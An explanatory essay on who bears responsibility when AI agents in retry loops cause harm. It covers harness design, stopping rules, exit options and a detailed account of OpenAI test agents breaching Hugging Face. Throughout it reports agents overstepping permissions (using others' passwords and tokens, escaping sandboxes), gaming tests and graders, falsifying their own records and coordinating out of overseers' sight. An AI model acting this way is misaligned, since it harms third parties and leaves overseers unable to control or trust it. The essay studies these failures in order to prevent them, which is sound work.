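# Who is responsible when an AI agent told to keep trying causes harm

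## How an agent loop works and who controls each part

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open web pages, read files, run programs and send messages. The model only produces text. The software, called the agent harness, carries out the actions the text calls for, returns the results to the model and determines whether the model runs again. People give agents goals in ordinary language and often leave them running for hours. In 2026, several agents pursuing such goals broke into computer systems, deceived people or deleted data, though nobody had asked them to. Who should answer for the harm depends partly on how this loop works and who controls each part.

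Suppose an office worker needs a sales report from a supplier's website and tells an agent to "keep trying until the report downloads". The site refuses because the worker's account doesn't have permission to view the report. The model tries a few other pages, writes that the account lacks access, and stops. The harness checks for the file, finds none, and restarts the model with a message that the task is unfinished. This repeats for hours that evening, until the agent comes across a colleague's password in a shared folder, logs in as the colleague, and downloads the report. The harness detects the file and ends the run. Nobody had given the agent any instructions about using other people's accounts.

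### The inner loop and the outer loop

The office worker's agent contains two loops, one inside the other. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the inner loop as it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command. If it is a tool call, the harness performs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a message, which can take hundreds of tool calls. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a Florida Atlantic University teaching page, shows the same loop in six lines of code and lists other ways it can end, including a limit on length and a refusal by the model.

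The outer loop belongs to the harness alone. In the password case the two fit together like this:

```
1   goal = "keep trying until the report downloads"
2   history = []
3   repeat:                                # OUTER LOOP
4       reply = model(goal, history)
5       while reply is a tool call:        # INNER LOOP
6           result = harness runs the tool
7           add reply and result to history
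8           reply = model(goal, history)
9       if the report is on disk: stop     # STOPPING CONDITION
10      add "not finished, try again" to history
```

When the model wrote that the account lacked access, it ended the inner loop with a true and useful answer. But line 9 checks only for a file, so the run can end only in success. A more careful designer would have added a rule that also ends the run when the model reports that it cannot proceed, or a cap on restarts. Programmers can use ready-made loops with or without such rules, and every extra pass gives the model another chance to find a bad way to complete the task.

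The outer loop keeps a task going past the point where the model alone would normally have declared it done. In *The Coming Loop*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) describes a pattern in which the model attempts the work and stops, and the harness then determines whether to continue. If so, the harness may resume the same session, insert another message, open a fresh session with altered context or pass the job to another machine. The check that triggers another round need not be an objective test like line 9, and many loops use a second model as the judge.

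Ronacher also observes that a loop amplifies whatever habits the model already has. The example is a harmless habit of patching code defensively where a redesign would be better, and the evidence is one programmer's experience. But a loop would amplify a slight tendency to work around obstacles in the same way.

This can also happen without an outer loop. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report on a model it released in February 2026, Anthropic describes a real case like the password one. A user inside the company wanted the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but the model had no login. Instead of asking the user for one, it searched an internal system, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. Anthropic's account doesn't mention the model being restarted.

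### What each party decides

Four parties shape a run: the prompt author, who writes the goal; the harness designer, who builds or configures the loop; the model developer, the company that trained the model; and the model itself.

| Party | What it decides | A choice that might have prevented the password login |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt author | The goal, and any limits on means, effort or time | Adding "use only my account, and tell me if the site refuses" |
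| Harness designer | Tools, permissions, restarts, stopping condition, monitoring | Keeping the shared folder out of reach, or stopping when the model reports a refusal |
| Model developer | The model's dispositions, through training | Training the model to leave other people's passwords alone |
| Model | Each step, within what the harness allows | Reporting the password without using it |

The prompt is rarely the work of one person, although the table makes it look that way. Bolin explains that in Codex, the harness assembles a list of tools, standing instructions, a description of the permissions in force and a note on the current folder before it adds the user's sentence. Each item has a role that affects its weight, and the user's role ranks below the system's and the developer's. The office worker's six words come last in a document that other people mostly wrote. The worker also typed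 "keep trying" only once, while the harness sent its own version of that instruction at every restart.

Some people have stopped writing prompts. Ronacher quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying "My job is to write loops." Anyone who works that way is both the prompt author and the harness designer.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, helps to separate the two roles by distinguishing an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and on how closely humans are involved. The worker's sentence gave the agent a great deal of autonomy but did not change its action-space, because a user's prompt cannot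 open a folder that the harness has closed. Since the folder was open, only the wording of the prompt and the model's training could have kept the agent from the password. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than they hold themselves, and the worker had no right to log in as a colleague.

Anthropic gave four of its models coding tasks that it had deliberately made impossible, and let each model continue until it either gave up or cheated. With minimal instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of cases. When the prompt asked it to say so if a task was infeasible, and not to fake a solution, it cheated in 23%. Across the four models, the added wording cut cheating by between a quarter and three-fifths. A prompt author who includes such instructions can therefore reduce the risk of cheating, but much of the risk remains.

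Opus 4.6 did worse in a related test, where Anthropic set it impossible tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The model often worked around the obstacle even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent that. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the rates are dated, but they suggest a division of control that probably still holds, in which the prompt affects some of the behaviour and the developer and harness designer control the rest.

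A prompt's wording can also encourage harmful behavior. The testing company Andon Labs had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business, with instructions to "do what it takes to maximize profits". The model lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with competitors. Anthropic was not certain how much the wording was to blame, but it warned developers to be more careful with prompts that tell this model to pursue only one narrow measure of success. "Keep trying until the report downloads" is a milder instruction, but it also gives the agent only one measure of success.

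The developer controls the model's behavior mainly through training. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing to ask. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. A harness can make this training ineffective, for example by replying that the task is unfinished when the model pauses at midnight to ask whether it may use the colleague's account.

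As agents become more capable, developers themselves point to the harness as the place to limit harm. Anthropic's engineers divide an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. They write that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage keeps growing as agents become more capable and companies give them more access. They conclude that engineers should cap the damage, for instance by controlling the agent's environment. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, likewise argues that capabilities are moving into the model while permissions and isolation have to stay in infrastructure that the model cannot override. Both sources have a commercial interest in the subject, since Anthropic sells models to the people who build harnesses, and Red Hat, which published Shaket's article, sells infrastructure. The engineering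 point still holds, because blocking an agent's access to a folder works whatever the model's dispositions are.

### Overlapping roles and other parties

One organisation can hold more than one of the four roles. IMDA notes that a company that builds its own agent and uses it is both provider and deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies the parties by the definitions in the EU's AI Act and treats a company that tests its own unreleased system as both provider and deployer.

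The largest incident of 2026 fits that description. According to the safety research group Redwood Research, OpenAI started a set of security experiments called ExploitGym in July, and about 700 of the agents involved attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) described the model as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the model, configured the environment and launched the runs, with no input from customers.

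Other parties can matter too. Test writers set goals for agents that other people run, and may make a task impossible by mistake. Tool suppliers control part of the boundary. The Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers only the harness's own command tool, and according to Bolin, tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. OpenAI gave some of its isolated models access to a package manager (a program for installing software) that another company had made and OpenAI hosted internally. In the password case, these parties would include the colleague who left a password in a shared folder and the supplier whose site accepted it without a further check.

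Researchers disagree about how to divide responsibility among so many parties. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers the owner, the user who triggered the act, the deploying organisation, the agent, the framework's developers and the model provider, but does not decide who is responsible. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses on the coordinating software as a stand-in for its designer's intent, yet gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain. That seems too hard on the office worker, who may not have known that the harness would override the model's report.

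*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) offers a more workable rule, that responsibility moves towards whoever made the relevant choice. In one example, a device causes damage if the same number comes up five times in a row. The chance is small but predictable, and a clear warning may shift responsibility from the designer to the user. By that reasoning, it matters a good deal whether the harness came with a warning that it restarts until the file exists, regardless of the model's output.

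### Four meanings of "responsible"

Some of the disagreement arises because the word "responsibility" has several meanings. *Hart on Responsibility* examines four that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished: the duties of a role, causing an outcome, liability, and the mental capacity to answer for one's acts. Hart illustrated them with a drunken sea captain who loses a ship. The captain is responsible for the passengers' safety and blames the storm for the wreck. Doctors find the captain sane, and a court imposes liability.

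For agent loops a slightly different division is more useful, because it separates blame from payment and looks forward as well as back.

Whether something caused the harm is a question of fact. The worker's sentence, the restart rule, the open folder and the model's choice all contributed to the login. Being a cause does not imply fault, since even a storm can cause a shipwreck.

Being to blame requires more, usually some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts two standards. The first requires a free choice made with actual knowledge of the facts. The worker was asleep when the agent logged in, so is not to blame by that standard. The second requires that someone caused the damage and should have foreseen it. The harness designer has a weaker defense here, having built a loop with no way to end in failure.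 *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) considers something more basic than either standard, the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. The worker and the designer plainly have that ability, but it is much less clear whether a model does.

A party can owe compensation without being to blame. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake despite having done nothing wrong, and a contract can shift the cost to a party who had no part in the events.

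Whoever can change the loop has a duty to prevent the harm from happening again, even if they were not to blame for the first incident. The harness designer could add an exit to the loop the day after an incident, while retraining a model takes longer.

Disclosure alone does not fulfil any of these responsibilities. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, criticises treating accountability as interchangeable with transparency or with liability. A company that publishes the full log of the agent's overnight run is being transparent, but this does not make the colleague's account any safer.

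### Cause and liability in law

Lawyers do not stop at asking whether one thing caused another. Courts differ in the details, but three ideas recur.

A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. The worker's instruction, the restart rule, the model's use of the password and the colleague's carelessness all pass that test, so it does little to narrow down who is responsible.

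Scope of liability, also called proximate cause, limits which consequences of a wrongful act the actor can be held legally responsible for. Suppose the harness designer was careless not to cap restarts. A huge computing bill is clearly within the scope of liability, but the login with a stolen password is within it only if unauthorised access was one of the risks that made the missing cap careless.

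An intervening act is a later act, by someone or something else, that may break the legal link between a first act and the harm. The worker would argue that the agent's use of the password was an intervening act. The colleague would reply that an order to keep trying, with no limit on how, made such a step foreseeable.

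## The Ralph loop and the rule that decides when an agent stops

The office worker's harness treated every stop as premature until the report arrived. Programmers built that rule into loops because coding agents used to stop too early. According to a guide by Future AGI, the agent would typically do part of a job, fill its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and stop, so someone had to restart it. A script can do the restarting instead. In July 2025 the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley named this remedy Ralph, after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who keeps going despite setbacks.

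The original is only a few lines long:

```
repeat forever:
    start the agent with an empty context
    give it the prompt file
    let it work until it stops
```

Each pass begins with no memory of the previous ones, so the agent works out where things stand from the files and version history that earlier passes left. The script has no test for success and no limit, so it runs until a person or another program ends it. In the podcast interview *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley argues that simple loops like this are changing the economics of writing code.

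Anthropic later released an official version for Claude Code, the *Ralph Loop* plugin, which runs the loop inside a single session. When the model tries to end the session, the harness runs a script called a "stop hook", which blocks the exit and sends the original prompt again. The loop ends when the model prints a set phrase, such as "DONE", or when the loop reaches an iteration limit. The user chooses both when starting the loop. According to the plugin's instructions, *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, the harness looks for one exact phrase, so users can't define one for success and another for being blocked. Unless the chosen phrase covers both, a stuck model can only keep working or print "DONE" when the work isn't done. The instructions recommend the iteration limit as the "primary safety mechanism".

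### What happens when the model tries to stop

By March 2026, Najt (2026) thought a separate script was hardly necessary, because agent software had become good at continuing until it finished a task. Anthropic then made the loop a built-in command, `/goal`, which Inventive HQ traces to a Claude Code release of May 11, 2026. The user types a condition, such as "all tests pass", and the agent starts work. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and returns one of three verdicts, according to Anthropic's manual page for the command, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. If the verdict is "not yet met", the harness starts another turn and passes on the evaluator's reason as guidance. "Met" ends the run as a success. "Impossible", which had no equivalent in the office worker's loop, also ends the run, and the harness records a failure.

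Claude Code has no default limit on turns for a goal. Anthropic tells users who want one to write it into the condition, for example "or stop after 20 turns". This limit is fairly soft, because the agent reports its progress against the clause and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. The harness also automatically pauses the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool, and clears the goal after certain errors that only the user can fix, such as running out of credit. Neither rule would affect an agent that is busy trying a colleague's password, because it keeps using tools.

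The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what appears in the conversation. If the agent weakens a test and then reports that all tests pass, the evaluator will notice only if the conversation shows the change. Anthropic suggests adding constraints to the condition, such as a ban on modifying other test files. That helps, but the agent's own account is still weak evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

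A goal doesn't change the agent's permissions. In manual mode, Claude Code still asks before any tool call that the user's settings don't already allow. For an unattended run, the user must separately switch on "auto mode", which removes those questions. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), an introductory article, recommends explicit caps such as "stop after 5 tries". But its most ambitious example, which has no cap, combines auto mode with an hourly routine whose goal is not to stop until the agent has dealt with every bug report it found.

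OpenAI's Codex has a command of the same name. The starter prompt in OpenAI's guide, *Follow a goal*, tells the agent to work on an objective "without stopping until" it reaches some verifiable end state. OpenAI tells users to name one stopping condition, say what the agent shouldn't change and specify what should make it pause. One of its examples sensibly tells the agent to stop when further changes would need guidance on policy. However, the guide mentions no default cap and describes a goal as "a background task you don't need to monitor".

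This makes it harder to blame the office worker for the wording of the prompt. "Keep trying until the report downloads" is close to the template that OpenAI offers its customers. A user who has read the advice about limits and ignored it has a weaker excuse. But both companies leave the user to write the most important limit, and the users who most need it are probably the least likely to know they have to write it.

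### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The effect of a missing cap depends on what can happen on each attempt. Suppose an attempt succeeds properly with chance s, succeeds by an exploit with chance e, and ends in an honest stop with chance g. Otherwise, the harness tries again. The chance that an attempt ends the run is then h = s + e + g.

The run reaches attempt t only if every earlier attempt settled nothing, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1). So the chance that it ends in an exploit on exactly attempt t is e × (1 − h)^(t−1). Adding these chances from the first attempt to the Nth gives a geometric series, which sums to:

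```
chance of an exploit within N attempts  =  e/h × (1 − (1 − h)^N)
```

The first factor, e/h, is the share of endings that are exploits. The second is the chance that the run ends within N attempts, which approaches 1 as N grows. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) derives the same formula, with an extra term for a monitor that can halt the agent.

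In the following cases e is always 0.1%, or one exploit per thousand attempts.

| Chance of proper success (s) | Chance of honest stop (g) | Cap on attempts (N) | Chance that the run ends in an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | none | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | none | certain |
| 0 | 1% | none | 9% |
| 0 | 10% | none | 1% |

In every row, the agent has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of using an exploit on each attempt. When it can solve the task, it finishes after about 20 attempts on average, usually long before it uses an exploit. When the task is impossible and the harness accepts no other ending, only an exploit can end the run, as in the password case. Even an exit that the agent takes once in a hundred attempts reduces the risk of an exploit from certainty to 9%.

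Bouke also rearranges the formula to find the largest cap on attempts that keeps the risk within a chosen limit. For an impossible task with no exit, a 5% limit allows 51 attempts. If the agent stops honestly on 1% of attempts, the cap can rise to 72. At 2%, the harness doesn't need a cap because the risk never reaches 5%, however long the run lasts.

Two parties can change e. Bouke splits it into the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and the chance that the environment lets the attempt through. Training and instructions mostly affect the first, while permissions mostly affect the second. If the harness designer closes the shared folder, the chance of that exploit falls to zero, however many attempts the agent makes. The value of g also depends on the harness, because a stop counts only if the harness accepts it. The office worker's model stopped honestly many times, but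 g was still zero because the harness didn't accept those stops. It was also zero in an Anthropic evaluation where a misconfigured abort command failed.

The formula assumes that the chances stay constant and that attempts are independent. Real agents break both assumptions, so its result can be too high or too low.

Suppose only one task in ten has an exploit within reach, and on those tasks the agent has a 1% chance of finding it on each attempt. Across all tasks, the average chance on the first attempt is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts on impossible tasks with no exit, only about 10% of runs will have ended in an exploit, compared with 63% in the table, because the other nine in ten tasks had no exploit to find. Similarly, a model that firmly refuses to use other people's passwords may well refuse on the thousandth attempt too, in which case the formula overstates the danger.

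It understates the danger when failed attempts push an agent towards worse ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, recorded what coding agents did when a fault blocked their work. On faults that needed outside help, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent's own tool results had shown that it was stuck, which took seven or eight steps on average. So e was close to zero at first and rose later. In OpenAI's data, misconduct also rises with the effort setting. The figures in the table are therefore better as a guide to which changes matter than as forecasts for any particular agent.

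### Giving agents a way out

Impossible tasks are useful for studying exits because any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut (*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, 2026). For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks from 349 repairs to real software and 103 shorter puzzles, taken from two standard collections of programming problems. They altered the tests that check an agent's code so that the tests contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible answers from the same code.

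In the main prompt, the researchers told the agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Agents could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. The researchers counted every pass as cheating. They tested eight models: GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and Qwen3-Coder, an open model. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some agents rewrote the tests, while others wrote code that detected a test and returned the answer needed to pass.

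The researchers then changed the conditions one at a time. All the results below are for the conflicting version.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest prompt to strictest | Puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Loosest prompt to strictest | Puzzles | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Looser prompt to strict | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Looser prompt to strict | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
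| One submission to several, with feedback | Software repairs | Average of those tested | 33% | 38% |
| Adding an option to abort | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Adding an option to abort | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

A stricter prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short puzzles but reduced it much less on realistic software tasks. The abort option reduced it more on those tasks, and this seems to be because it changed how the harness responded. The strict prompt already told agents to stop at a flawed test, but the harness required a fixed number of turns and answered each failed submission with more feedback. With the abort option, an agent could write a set phrase asking for human intervention, and the harness ended the run at once. GPT-5 cheated about a sixth as often with this option.

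Bouke notes that Zhong and colleagues did not record aborts as a separate outcome, so the figures don't show whether the option only gave agents an exit or also made those that continued less likely to cheat. The option also had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Another remedy was to hide the tests, which cut cheating almost to zero but also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the agents from rewriting them, though the agents could still cheat in other ways. Some programmers already build loops with this kind of protection. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, warns that a loop will optimize any measure it can reach, including a bad one. Kenny's agents can freely edit the product's code but not the files that define how the harness scores it.

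The models in ImpossibleBench are now old, and newer ones vary a great deal. *The Memory Trap* (2026) used the same benchmark on later Claude models. Among runs that finished within the message limit, Opus 4.7 cheated in 88%, Opus 4.8 in 60%, Sonnet 5 in 30% and Fable 5 in 22%. The rates rose to 95% for Opus 4.8, 49% for Sonnet 5 and 34% for Fable 5 when the agents carried over notes from earlier, harmless sessions. This is further evidence against treating attempts as independent. It matters for Ralph loops because they save progress in files for the next pass to read, so cheating can carry over through those files even after the model's context is cleared.

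Developers can also change this behavior quickly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined programming tasks that models appeared to have passed on a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. Claude Fable 5 had broken the rules in 36 of 49 tasks, and its successor Fable 5.1 in 4 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had broken them in 71 of 104, and GPT-6 Astra in none of 96. But a low rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Fable 5, which often broke the rules on SWE-bench Pro, broke none in 295 tasks on the MCP Atlas benchmark. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten categories of task, finds that current models are still highly prone to cheating.

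Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more. AISI later found no clear link between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, although every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models. If that is right, a developer can't excuse a high rate of cheating as an unavoidable result of making a model more capable.

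### Permission to quit

An exit can also help when a task is possible but risky. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios involving simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions in each scenario were harmless but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to grant delivery access to a person but doesn't make clear which person, so an agent that guesses may open the door to a stranger.

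The researchers compared three prompts. The first gave agents no option to quit. The second let them quit whenever they wanted. The third required them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A separate model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, and the explicit duty to quit raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average under the third prompt. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose the most, from 1.01 to 2.22. It quit in 72% of the scenarios, and its helpfulness barely changed. GPT-5 started much higher, at 1.78, and reached 2.11 while quitting only 12% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, never quit under the third prompt, and its safety score fell slightly.

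The study by Chen and colleagues is closer to everyday coding work and uses more recent models. They took 102 repair tasks that agents could in principle solve and introduced faults into the environment. Some faults needed outside help, for example when the agent had no right to edit the file containing the bug. Others went away if the agent tried again. Each agent had 80 steps. Even the basic harness let agents end a run honestly by submitting work marked as unverified. The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a human and told agents to use it for persistent faults.

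They ran eight models under both conditions, 19,371 runs in all. Two were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol and Terra, and two were Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and two sizes of Qwen3-Coder. On faults that needed outside help, the tool had these effects:

| Measure | Basic harness | With the handoff tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used up all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
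| Average tool calls after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling the tests that the agent was supposed to pass. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 to conclude that only a person with higher privileges could restore its access. It still kept retrying, tried to obtain those privileges itself and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when it ran out of steps.

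In 98.6% of the blocked runs with the basic harness, the agents had enough evidence to tell that they were stuck, but many carried on. A lower step cap would have ended some of these runs sooner, but an agent can make unsafe requests before it reaches a cap. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4.1% of blocked runs, although it always stopped on its own before the 80-step limit.

The smaller Qwen model used the handoff tool in only about a fifth of the blocked runs, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness. When the record showed a pattern such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change permissions, the monitor reminded the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed request for help. On a fresh set of tasks, handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script repaired the environment after each accepted handoff and let the agent continue, and the share of blocked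 tasks that ended in a working repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The researchers changed only the harness, so a harness designer can't put all the blame on the model developer for an agent that keeps trying when it is blocked.

### The cost of stopping early

The obvious objection is that users want agents to persist. They start a loop so they can come back to finished work, and an agent that can easily stop may give up on problems it could have solved. Ronacher, who is wary of loops for code that has to last, says they already work astonishingly well for translating programs from one language to another and for testing ways to make software faster. The agent tries something, measures the result, discards failures and continues. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised success on the ordinary, solvable repairs from 80% to 83%.

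The arithmetic partly supports the objection. Take the solvable task from the first row of the table, with s = 5%, e = 0.1% and no cap. Without an exit, 98% of runs succeed properly and 2% end in an exploit. If the agent also stops honestly 1% of the time, proper successes fall to 82%, but exploits fall only to 1.6%. The exit was very useful on an impossible task, but it isn't worth having here unless an exploit would do very large harm. Harness designers usually don't know in advance which kind of task they have, so they need an exit that agents take much more often when they are stuck than when they are making progress.

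Bonagiri and colleagues' average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates how much some models lost when they were able to quit. The average includes several open models that hardly ever quit and whose helpfulness scores rose slightly. Among the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average, while safety rose by 0.64. GPT-4o lost 0.31 in helpfulness, more than a quarter of its original score. The scenarios also favored quitting, because the researchers used a set designed to be ambiguous and dangerous. They did not measure how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon routine work.

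Chen and colleagues offer a fairer test, because they included tasks without faults and faults that went away on their own. On the tasks without faults, the handoff tool made no consistent difference, with changes in success rate ranging from minus 3.9 to plus 3.9 percentage points across models. It did the clearest harm on temporary faults. In ten runs, an agent handed over empty work although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The monitor for the small Qwen model left its success rate on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, at 49.0% compared with 50.3%.

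Giving agents an easy way to stop can therefore make some of them give up too soon, but the measured loss is mostly small, and a harness designer can reduce it by requiring a retry before a handoff. A handoff also takes up someone's time. A judging model rated 74% of the requests for help as sufficient for a person to act on. Most of the rest left out what the agent had already done or checked, and a better form could require that information.

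But the harm from an exploit can be much larger, and it often falls on someone else. If the office worker's agent gives up at seven in the evening, the worker gets the report a day late. If it keeps going, it puts the colleague's account at risk, although the colleague gains nothing from the agent's persistence and had no say in the cap. This gives harness designers a reason to turn on an exit and a cap by default and let users request a longer run.

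## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without a tight cap or what it later called a "safe exit". Within six days, about 700 of its agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators later examined most parts of the agent loop, so the incident is useful for judging how much each part contributed. It is little help in dividing blame between companies, because OpenAI controlled both the models and the harness.

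### The test

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks use real flaws in everyday programs, a browser engine and the Linux operating system. The agent receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data it can reach only by taking control of the target. A second AI model reads the record of the run and checks whether the agent used the assigned flaw.

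Wang and colleagues, two of whom worked at OpenAI, published their results in May 2026. They gave each agent one two-hour attempt. Even in that time, agents often left the assigned route. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them came through a flaw other than the assigned one. Occasionally an agent decided that its assigned flaw was unusable and looked for new ones. Other models tended to give up. Claude Opus 4.7 often judged the flaw unusable and stopped, and it averaged only 14 minutes per task. Wang and colleagues warned that some tasks might be impossible, since not every task had a known working solution.

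In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and let many of them run for days. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had a good reason, because the filters would have spoiled the measurement. When Wang and colleagues left them on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88% of runs. But OpenAI also ran the test without the monitors it uses elsewhere to read agents' reasoning, although those would not have interfered with the measurement.

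### Earlier break-outs

By then, agents had been getting around OpenAI's isolation for two months. Many of them had no internet access, but they could install software through OpenAI's internal package manager, Artifactory. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to a training task on May 8. OpenAI had mistakenly made the task impossible, because it referred to files on Google Drive that the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to reach them through the package manager, failed, and left a file behind.

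Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the package manager: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. They didn't need a security exploit to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

By May 26, some agents had used a security exploit to reach the internet through the package manager, partly with help from the notes. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package manager, and on July 4 their traffic brought it down. OpenAI's staff found the break-in, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the package manager. Rebuilding it also erased the notes. The security tests resumed on July 7.

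### From a request for help to an attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the following days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

On the evening of July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the target program threw away the output of the flawed code. The agent had noticed that other agents were using the same package manager and could see any folders it created there. It created one whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

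Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could calculate the right one without attacking its target. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and their reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the later work on the board was aimed at deceiving that grader. Some agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones. Others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied managed this in small tests.

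Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for data that would reveal how the grader worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face logins that had leaked onto the public internet, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents discovered flaws in Hugging Face's systems that let them read confidential files and then run commands. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. OpenAI says they took under 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They copied four private code repositories and some private data.

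Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. The attack faded, and on July 13 Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

None of this could have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI had left the second check out of its version of the test, so an agent could have passed on the first evening by submitting the flag it had calculated.

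### Unsolved tasks and long runs

OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of its models. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. But the number of impossible tasks could also be higher. Wijk and colleagues report that the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to attack through the assigned flaw. The two figures are probably compatible, because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, so a task that was impossible as set could still count as solved if an agent got the flag another way. By either figure, OpenAI gave thousands of agents a goal they could not reach, or had very little chance of reaching, by the permitted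 route.

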